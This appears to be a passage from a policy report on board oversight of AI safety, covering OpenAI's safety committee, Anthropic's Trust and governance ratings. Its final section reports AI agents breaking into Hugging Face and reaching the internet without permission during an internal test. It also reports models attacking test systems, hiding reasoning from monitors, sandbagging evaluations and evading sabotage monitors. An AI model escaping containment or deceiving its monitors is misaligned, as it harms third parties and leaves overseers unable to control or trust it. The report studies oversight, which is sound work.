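The committee's clearest power comes at the sixth step, when the company has usually settled on a launch date. The committee can intervene earlier by asking questions. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said its requests for more information before its final review had caused a delay in many other cases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a critical review of the restructuring and called the testimony encouraging.

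Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee uses its power, and it goes well beyond anything in the public record of Boeing's safety committee. But Kolter was describing his own committee, under oath, in a case against the company. The published account does not give the models, the dates or the length of the delays, so either formal request could have come before the restructuring. A two-day delay to finish a report would also be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay to fix a safeguard.

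The committee is more vulnerable at the second step. If the advisory group decides that a model has not reached High, it may recommend no further action, and the directors see what looks like a routine launch. In doubtful cases, the group also decides whether the framework applies to a model at all. A committee that relies on the group's conclusions can overrule a bad decision about safeguards, but it may never hear about a bad decision on capability unless a staff member or outside tester raises it.

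The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. That judgement would be difficult to make fairly under competitive pressure, so this is one of the situations where the committee's right to halt a release that the framework permits would matter most.

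The framework and the memorandum are not fully consistent about the committee's power. The framework, which predates the restructuring, gives the board rather than the committee the power to reverse leadership's decisions. The memorandum should prevail because it is later and a state can enforce it, but an employee who read only the framework would underestimate the committee's power.

OpenAI has been slow to correct this. The framework calls for a review at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain noted that by September 2026 the document was 17 months old and still described the company as it was before the restructuring. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There was also a dispute that month over whether OpenAI still had its preparedness team, which handled the first step of the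 process by assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

A separate policy, published in May 2026, explains how OpenAI meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The campaigners called the new policy a watered-down version of the framework, partly because it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders. They worry that OpenAI will take the narrower policy more seriously because California can fine a company for breaking it.

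OpenAI's more recent proposals would add checks before the launch decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The first review would help with internal use, a gap in the committee's 2024 mandate. The committee's role is still vague, because the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC, wording that does not require anyone to wait for the directors.

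### The six conditions a year later

| Condition | September 2024 | After the restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Four directors from outside management | The chair must also stay off the company's board; other members need not |
| Appointment and removal | No published terms or protection from removal; Altman on the board | The same, on the Foundation's board |
| Access to information | Briefings from company leadership | The chair attends the company's board meetings and receives its directors' papers |
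| Power to stop | Authority to delay a release "along with the full board" | Authority to halt a release, even one that the safety framework permits |
| Own resources | No budget or staff announced | A right to free staff and services from the company, but no known oversight staff |
| Disclosure | A few sentences in an announcement | The main powers are public; the resolution and contracts behind them are not |

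The committee's power to stop improved most, at least in what outsiders can verify. Its access to information also improved, because its chair receives the same papers as the company's directors, so executives can no longer tell the chair one thing about safety and the directors another. Executives can still give both the same incomplete account, and Toner had complained that the old board's directors were misinformed.

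The terms on resources are better than they look in the table. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, without charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. This comes close to an audit committee's right to set its advisers' pay, but it only helps if the Foundation uses it. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any employee dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, whom a supervisor does not necessarily need. His description was still odd, because the Foundation's committee can halt the company's releases.

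Appointment and removal remain the committee's weak point. The memorandum named Kolter as chair when the restructuring took effect but gave him no fixed term. A majority of the Foundation's directors could presumably replace a chair who had blocked an important launch, as long as the successor also stayed off the company's board. The attorneys general would probably notice, but replacing the chair would not in itself violate the memorandum.

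### Two boards with mostly the same people

The main objection to the new structure is that the Foundation supervises a company run by its own directors. Not For Private Gain listed ten Foundation directors in September 2026: Taylor, Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez and Robin Vince. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has since joined its board and the SSC, but is only a non-voting observer at the company. If nobody else has joined or left, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors serve on both boards.

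If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman are still on the committee, as they were in 2024, three of its five members are also directors of the company whose releases they may have to halt.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overstates the case, because the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in 2023, though it could not make the decision last. Kolter has since testified about the delays, but those came from the committee. There is no known case of the Foundation's board overruling the company's board, and it is hard to imagine one while nine people sit on both boards.

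The attorneys general have a better answer than critics usually acknowledge. Directors who sit on both boards would ordinarily owe one duty to a charity and another to a business with shareholders. But on safety and security, the company's directors must also consider only the mission, so the duty is the same on both boards. Another argument for some overlap is practical, since directors who attend only the Foundation's meetings may know too little about the company to supervise it.

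A director with an identical duty still faces other pressures. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Removals are therefore unlikely, and the Foundation would choose the replacements anyway.

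According to the campaigners, six of the ten directors had commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Vélez and Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo, whose company Quora also buys from OpenAI, was the only one of the six still on the committee after Altman and Taylor left it in September 2024. The memorandum requires most of the company's board to be independent but lets that board decide which outside interests compromise a director's judgement.

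Even if the boards were completely separate, the Foundation would still have a financial interest in OpenAI's share price. Its endowment consists largely of OpenAI shares, and it will receive more shares if their value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this could bias the committee towards speed. The mission-only rule forbids directors to protect the share price for its own sake, but they could tell themselves that a richer Foundation can do more good.

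Jennings and Bonta addressed the overlap with three measures: a chair who sits only on the Foundation's board, another Foundation-only director within a year, and annual training for dual directors on their duties to each board. The training is the weakest measure because the company's chief compliance officer helps to give it, so a company employee teaches directors when to put the company's interests aside. Jennings has also said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom".

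OpenAI has said little in reply. Route Fifty reported that it did not answer a request from the news site CalMatters for details of how it would protect the Foundation's independence. When it appointed Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and linked the appointment to the commitments made to the two states. It did not explain why the other nine directors needed seats on both boards.

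Christiano is the second Foundation-only director that Delaware's terms call for. California's version calls for one "current" director besides the chair to serve only on the Foundation's board. Read strictly, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025 and would have to leave the company's board. The campaigners read the term more loosely, and a court probably would too. But the strict reading would help the committee more, because if D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman gave up a seat on the company's board, three of the committee's five members would have no vote on the board they oversee.

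## Safety oversight at the other developers, and how outsiders rated it

Before the White House accord of September 2026, almost no other developer had an equivalent of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies and found a clear role for a board committee at only two, OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver. Most of the others explained how executives decide whether to release a model, but not who could overrule them. Anthropic's framework had no designated committee, though the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors.

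### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic leaves its main safety decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether the benefits justify them. Staff experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. They send the report, with the employees' criticisms, to the board and the Trust only after making these decisions.

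The officer also interprets the policy, reviews major contracts, makes sure the work has enough resources and receives complaints that the company has broken its own rules. An officer who approved a release is poorly placed to investigate a complaint about it. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff complain instead to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board also gets a quarterly update on complaints, including those the company could not substantiate.

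The policy gives the board and the Trust a veto in one case. Anthropic might argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little to the overall danger because competitors will release similar models anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. A check makes sense here because every developer could make the same argument and go ahead at the same time.

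However, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role", so the executives who write the report would probably decide. The veto also applies only to periodic reports, not to launches. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it has to publish an analysis of the risks, but the directors do not have to approve it. They could still stop the release by a majority vote, as any board can, but they would have to raise the matter themselves.

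### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, introduced the veto and the Risk Reports. It also weakened Anthropic's promise to pause development and deployment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause both if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

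Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay "highly capable" models only under conditions that depend on competitors. These are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case and it cannot yet match them. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind.

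Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. That is a serious argument about competition, but the change makes a director's job harder. Under the old rule, a director who wanted to delay a model could ask whether the company had met its own standard. Now she may first have to find out what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company may still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so the board can still stop a model but no longer has a rule for when to do so.

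The board and the Trust may also hear about decisions later under version 3.0 than under version 2.2. Under version 2.2, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, the Trust received each deployment decision and the supporting evidence before Anthropic went ahead. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promises to give both bodies the Risk Report promptly after the executives approve it, but not necessarily before a given launch.

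The Trust regained some influence on 29 April 2026, when version 3.2 (Anthropic, 2026) gave the trustees the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. Two months earlier, the company had only promised to consult them about the choice of reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they see the report with very few redactions. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not disclose trade secrets, but they may criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

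This improves the trustees' access to information more than another briefing from management would, because they can get an expert opinion that the executives did not write. Anthropic does not have to wait for the outside review, but it says it will try to have such reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later. Unless the Trust requests one, a full review is compulsory only when a report covers highly capable models and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

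Anthropic's commitments to its employees weakened slightly over the same period. In version 3.0, it promised to give the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and to have separate internal reviewers look for weaknesses in them. By version 3.4, it promised the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, and it had replaced the requirement for separate reviewers with a promise to ask for internal feedback.

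All these rights are set out in the policy, which the board can change without the trustees' consent. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees. A majority of directors could therefore remove the Trust's veto over Risk Reports, and the trustees' main remedy would be to replace the directors they had elected.

### Who controls Anthropic's board

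The Trust gained its promised majority when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic listed the other six directors as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell. Daniela Amodei is the company's president and Dario's sister. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. It would have to persuade its appointees on the board to do so, or elect others who would.

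The Trust may not control four of the seven seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing provides for the Trust to elect three directors on its own and other shareholders to elect three. The Trust also nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If that is right, the Trust can fill only three seats against the founders' wishes. This detail needs some caution because the article is a rewritten news report and other coverage of the prospectus mentions only a power to elect a majority.

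Because the Trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, which does not need an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The Trust's role in electing directors was meant to make the board more independent of insiders, but it has allowed an insider to help choose them. She also chairs the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed to stop its chief executive from chairing the board. A chair who is the chief executive's sister and works under him raises much the same concern.

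Anthropic's draft prospectus, which Reuters saw in late September 2026, also describes a company owned by the seven co-founders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not elect. The founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so four of them could outvote all other shareholders on those matters.

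This could make the Trust either safer or weaker. Changes to the Trust normally need the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders can act without the trustees. If the founders' share counts towards that supermajority, outside investors can never reach it alone, and the founders would need fewer allies to reach it. At a hypothetical threshold of 75%, the founders would need another 24.9 percentage points, about half of the remaining 49.9. At 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes.

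The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their financial motive to weaken the Trust. But they might still want to weaken it if they sincerely disagreed with the trustees about a model. According to Head Topics, Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told reporters that the Trust could hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but a board that includes Sam Altman can presumably replace its members. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, since they choose their own successors and have no stake in the company, but they can influence a release only through directors, reports and advice. Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees that Anthropic named in 2023, joined OpenAI's committee in 2026.

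By October 2026 Anthropic also had a safety and risk committee on its board, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell.

### Management councils at the other companies

A management council is a group of executives or other employees who make safety decisions or advise on them. A board committee supervises those executives. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a Frontier AI Governance Board that is a management council despite its name. Its four members are the company's chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also a management body. Such groups know the models much better than part-time directors do and can meet at short notice, but they cannot overrule the chief executive, because they work for him.

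**Google DeepMind** is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's framework leaves reviews of the policy to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee. The difference matters because DeepMind is a subsidiary. A council of senior Google executives, like the one reporters described in 2021, could overrule the lab's managers, but those executives also want the lab's models for Google's products. Only Alphabet's directors can overrule its chief executive.

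At **Meta**, the framework gives decisions to a leadership team. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controlling shareholder, so he could replace the members of an independent committee that resisted him. Other investors have little leverage. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had raised the subject at annual meetings. The settlement came from outside pressure rather than shareholders' votes. It concerned social media, but Zuckerberg also controls Meta's AI work.

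**xAI** has a similar problem. It is now part of SpaceX, whose stock-market listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive. xAI's framework has some of the stronger protections for employees who report violations, including those who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. But its rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model are vague, and the study found little or nothing in the framework about board oversight.

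**Microsoft** has the most developed arrangements below board level. It delegates authority over risks to named senior executives, puts its framework within the scope of independent internal audit and protects staff who raise concerns. This resembles the "three lines of defence" model that banks use. However, internal audit usually finds problems after the event. It might not have stopped the public test of GPT-4 in India, which Microsoft may have run without clearance from its joint safety board with OpenAI.

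### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and her colleagues did the study at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. The study covered the companies that had published frameworks after promising to at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Six other companies that made the promise, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one.

The researchers used 65 criteria, taken mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They divided these into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% meant the company's framework did not mention the matter, 25% that it covered it partly, 75% that it covered it in substantial detail, and 100% that it met the highest possible standard. A promise that a company "will" do something scored higher than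 a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI came second with 33%. Anthropic's narrow lead came largely from governance. OpenAI averaged about three percentage points higher across the other three groups.

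The table gives the governance results for six large developers.

| Developer | Governance overall | Board risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | Outside audit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% or less | 0% | 10% | 10% |
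| Meta | 15% | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Naver also scored 90% for its board committee, because its framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. The nine companies other than Naver, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 10% or less. Weaknesses in other areas kept Naver's overall governance score to 18%, below the median of 20%.

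OpenAI's 90% score shows that the company described a board committee clearly, which few companies did, but it does not measure the committee's independence. The score is based on the Preparedness Framework, under which only the full board can reverse a decision. The researchers did not score the memorandum with California, which gives the committee its own power to halt a release, or the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

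The frameworks covered executives' decision-making much better than oversight of those executives. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, but seven scored 0% for internal audit, and only G42 had a proper management committee for risk. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, although Anthropic has since given its outside reviewers considerable freedom to publish.

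The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would get 75% for governance, 55 points above the median and the largest gap among the four groups of criteria. They suggest that companies could close much of this gap by adopting methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas measuring the risks of AI may require methods that do not yet exist. This is persuasive for internal audit and named risk owners, which need no scientific breakthrough. It is harder to judge for the practices that came from G42, which scored 90% for its management committee and for its annual outside audits, because a company with less capable models gives up less by promising them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the study discloses, so the high scores may partly reflect the researchers' own ideas about what a framework should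 contain.

### Published promises and actual conduct

The study rated companies' written frameworks rather than their behaviour, so a company would score well for detailed promises even if it broke them. A company with a short framework would score badly even if its internal controls were excellent. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that companies should still publish this information, because outsiders cannot otherwise hold them to it.

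xAI shows how far apart promises and conduct can be. It released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the equivalent of OpenAI's system cards, although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. In August xAI published a final version without those thresholds. It had also changed several promises from "would" to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

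The scores also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's 49% is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it replaced two months after the study came out. A new rating would have to weigh the Trust's stronger role in outside reviews against the weaker promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had at least explained the change at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

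Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares AI labs' voluntary commitments with five other arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and US regulation of medical devices, and considers the voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six. The ratings are one person's judgement, but Anthropic's policy illustrates this weakness, since the company that has to follow the rules also interprets and amends them.

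The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, uses a wider range of evidence. Its 33 indicators, in six areas, cover matters such as safety research and model cards as well as frameworks. The rankings reflect this difference. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind overall, by 21% to 20%, because Meta made more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring its models after release. The Index rated Google DeepMind higher than Meta, as did AI Lab Watch, another rating project, which gave them 20% and 5%.

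Good research and detailed model cards suggest that a company takes safety seriously, but they are limited evidence of board oversight. They come from the staff whose managers a board is supposed to supervise, and they do not show whether a director could delay a model against the chief executive's wishes. SaferAI's narrower method is more useful on that question, although a low score is a sign that the company has disclosed little, not proof that nobody is in charge.

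### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria.

The Code asks companies to assign responsibility for the oversight, ownership, support and assurance of risk. For example, if a model might help hackers, an executive should own that risk and answer for it. Specialists should support her with tests and advice and challenge her conclusions. Others should provide assurance by independently checking that the safeguards work, and a body above her should oversee how she handles the risk. One committee cannot do all four jobs well because it would be checking its own work, as OpenAI's first safety committee did in 2024.

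SaferAI considers some of its study's criteria similar to the Code's, though it did not design the study to test compliance with the Code. The scores suggest that companies had adopted different parts of the scheme. Microsoft was the clearest about who owns risks, scoring 75%. OpenAI scored 90% for both its advisory group and its board committee, but 0% for internal audit. Anthropic commissions an outside review roughly once a year of whether it has followed its policy, but the reviewers check procedures rather than whether the safeguards work.

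Companies' voluntary frameworks may also become a poorer guide to what they have promised regulators. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published a policy for California and the EU in May 2026. SaferAI rated Anthropic's voluntary policy because it was more comprehensive than the compliance framework. However, Anthropic can amend the voluntary policy with its board's agreement, and regulators have more power to enforce the promises in a compliance document.

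## The committees and the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test inside OpenAI. Hugging Face hosts models and data for other AI developers. By the end of September OpenAI had paused training twice, released the first model it had rated a Critical cyber risk, and decided not to release that model's successor. All of this fell within the remit of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which could halt releases and oversaw how OpenAI developed its models, but what the committee did is much harder to establish.

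### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first entry appeared on an unauthorised message board on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, which takes its dates from an account OpenAI published on 26 August. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not understand the implications. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations in July. The agents quickly had a board running again, and between 10 and 12 July they found and used credentials for Hugging Face.

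OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. Its president, Greg Brockman, later conceded in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated the models' real-world cyber capabilities.

In a letter to Sam Altman, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) described signs of a wider campaign. He wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and that they suspected the company had known about the site by June. He also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given its outside investigators, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, data on only one week. These claims are second-hand, and OpenAI may dispute some of them. The missed warning in late May is better supported because OpenAI reported it.

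The committee's strongest power would not have prevented the break-in, because it applies to releases and the agents were in an internal test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later testing suggested that the safeguards on the company's public products would have stopped the agents. If so, the internal test had weaker safeguards than the public products.

The committee also oversaw development, which in principle included the test. To act in time, its members needed to hear about the May sighting before the evaluations resumed. A rule that staff must report serious incidents to directors might not have been enough, since the team that saw the agent did not recognise how serious the sighting was. A running register of incidents, like the one Boeing's safety committee received, can include events nobody has explained yet. It could have prompted a director to ask why the tests were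 resuming while an agent's internet access was still unexplained.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who opened an investigation in September, focused on a later stage. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not taken more drastic action once researchers knew its agents had gone rogue, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then, only staff could have reacted fast enough, though a committee that meets every few weeks could have made a difference in June.

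### A training pause and a Critical model

After the break-in, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, while it isolated its training systems better and expanded monitoring. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was also shifting resources towards safety. Some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra stayed paused for longer.

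Astra had played no part in the break-in but raised a separate concern. On 7 August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters that with the right tools Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

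Four days before confirming the rating, OpenAI had restarted the large training run for Astra's future versions, saying that new safety and security requirements were in place. As with delayed releases, it did not say who had judged the requirements met. It may have been the same people who wanted to resume training.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced cyber abilities. The evidence on its safety was mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

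OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Developers monitor these models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Astra had more control over this text than Sol and was less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

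These results make some of the good news harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. That could mean Astra behaved better or that it was better at hiding its intentions. The test based on Hugging Face is stronger evidence because it measures what the model did, although Astra may have recognised it as a test. OpenAI counters that Astra evaded monitors mainly when told to and broke restrictions less often overall.

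That is a reasonable argument for a limited release, and an independent committee should have examined it closely. A director could have asked how many of the 54,000 results depended on reading the model's reasoning, or whether outside testers agreed with OpenAI's interpretation. It isn't publicly known whether anyone on the SSC asked such questions.

### A second pause and a model withheld

Later in September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, defended the company's high standard for releases in a statement (Israel National News, *OpenAI scraps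 new AI model release over safety standards*). Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive, later told British MPs that the model "didn’t refuse enough" and had not progressed enough with alignment (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). Neither executive mentioned the committee in the quoted remarks.

Withholding a finished model is costly, so OpenAI's decision to do so is the best evidence that it would put safety ahead of a launch. But the decision is weak evidence of independent oversight, because management seems to have agreed with it. Executives had their own reasons to hold back, since the company was under Senate investigation and had just had another containment failure. A board committee's power to stop a launch is tested only when management wants to go ahead, and no such dispute over Astra or its successor has become public.

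The day after the announcement, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the already released model. It is unclear whether the committee's briefings on "major model releases" cover a new product built on an existing model, though an always-on agent may create more risk than a modest upgrade to a chatbot.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after teams of agents had attacked its new defences and it had fixed the flaws they found. It announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood had disclosed further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting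 its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

### Who made the decisions

In its two September announcements about Astra, OpenAI attributed every decision to "we" and mentioned neither the committee nor the boards. But in 2024, it cited a review by the committee when it announced the launch of o1, a far less dangerous model.

The Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to management, and management most likely made all of these decisions. The committee was probably briefed on Astra at least, since OpenAI's first Critical model must have counted as a major release. There is less reason to think it took part in the training pauses. Nothing public shows that it ordered, changed or objected to any of the decisions.

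Some reporters described the committee as having a much larger role. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. That goes further than OpenAI's 2024 wording, quoted by Peters in The Verge, which had the committee act "along with the full board". It is close, however, to the 2025 agreements with California and Delaware.

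The committee's role in the release of Astra depends on the unpublished contract that defines its approval right. If the contract requires the committee to approve each major launch, "final say" is accurate and the members must have agreed to release Astra. If it only allows them to object, the company could have released Astra without any decision from them.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, could clarify this but has said very little. According to Fortune (2025), he said in November 2025 that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he cited confidentiality and would not say whether it had ever halted one. In May 2026 he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, but this was too early to cover the break-in or Astra. TechCrunch reported in September that he had not commented publicly on the incidents and that OpenAI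 had not responded when asked for his views.

OpenAI could say when it told the committee about the break-in, and whether the committee reviewed Astra, without revealing what the members discussed. Keeping those discussions confidential may make executives more candid with directors, and a public argument over a weak safeguard could help attackers.

Blumenthal asked for much of this information by 24 September. He wanted to know when the committee had learned of the breaches, what role it played in the investigation, and whether anyone had rejected its recommendations. His letter described it as a body that makes recommendations to the board, which was the mandate OpenAI gave it in May 2024. He might also have asked whether the committee had ordered any safety measures, since it could by then do so itself. No reply from OpenAI appears to be public.

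Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that OpenAI's answer to his earlier questions was "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs he had asked for.

### Anthropic's rules for a halt

Google, Meta and Anthropic also reported in 2026 that AI systems had escaped from test environments, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations that year. Its Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve halting or restarting testing, although the directors could have overruled the executives on either decision.

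Board approval matters least when executives want to halt a risky test, because they are already being cautious. A rule requiring a director's consent to resume the test would be more useful, and OpenAI's committee would benefit from it too.

### Paul Christiano joins the committee

The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the SSC on 9 September, six days after Astra's release. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the method of training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. He then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government.

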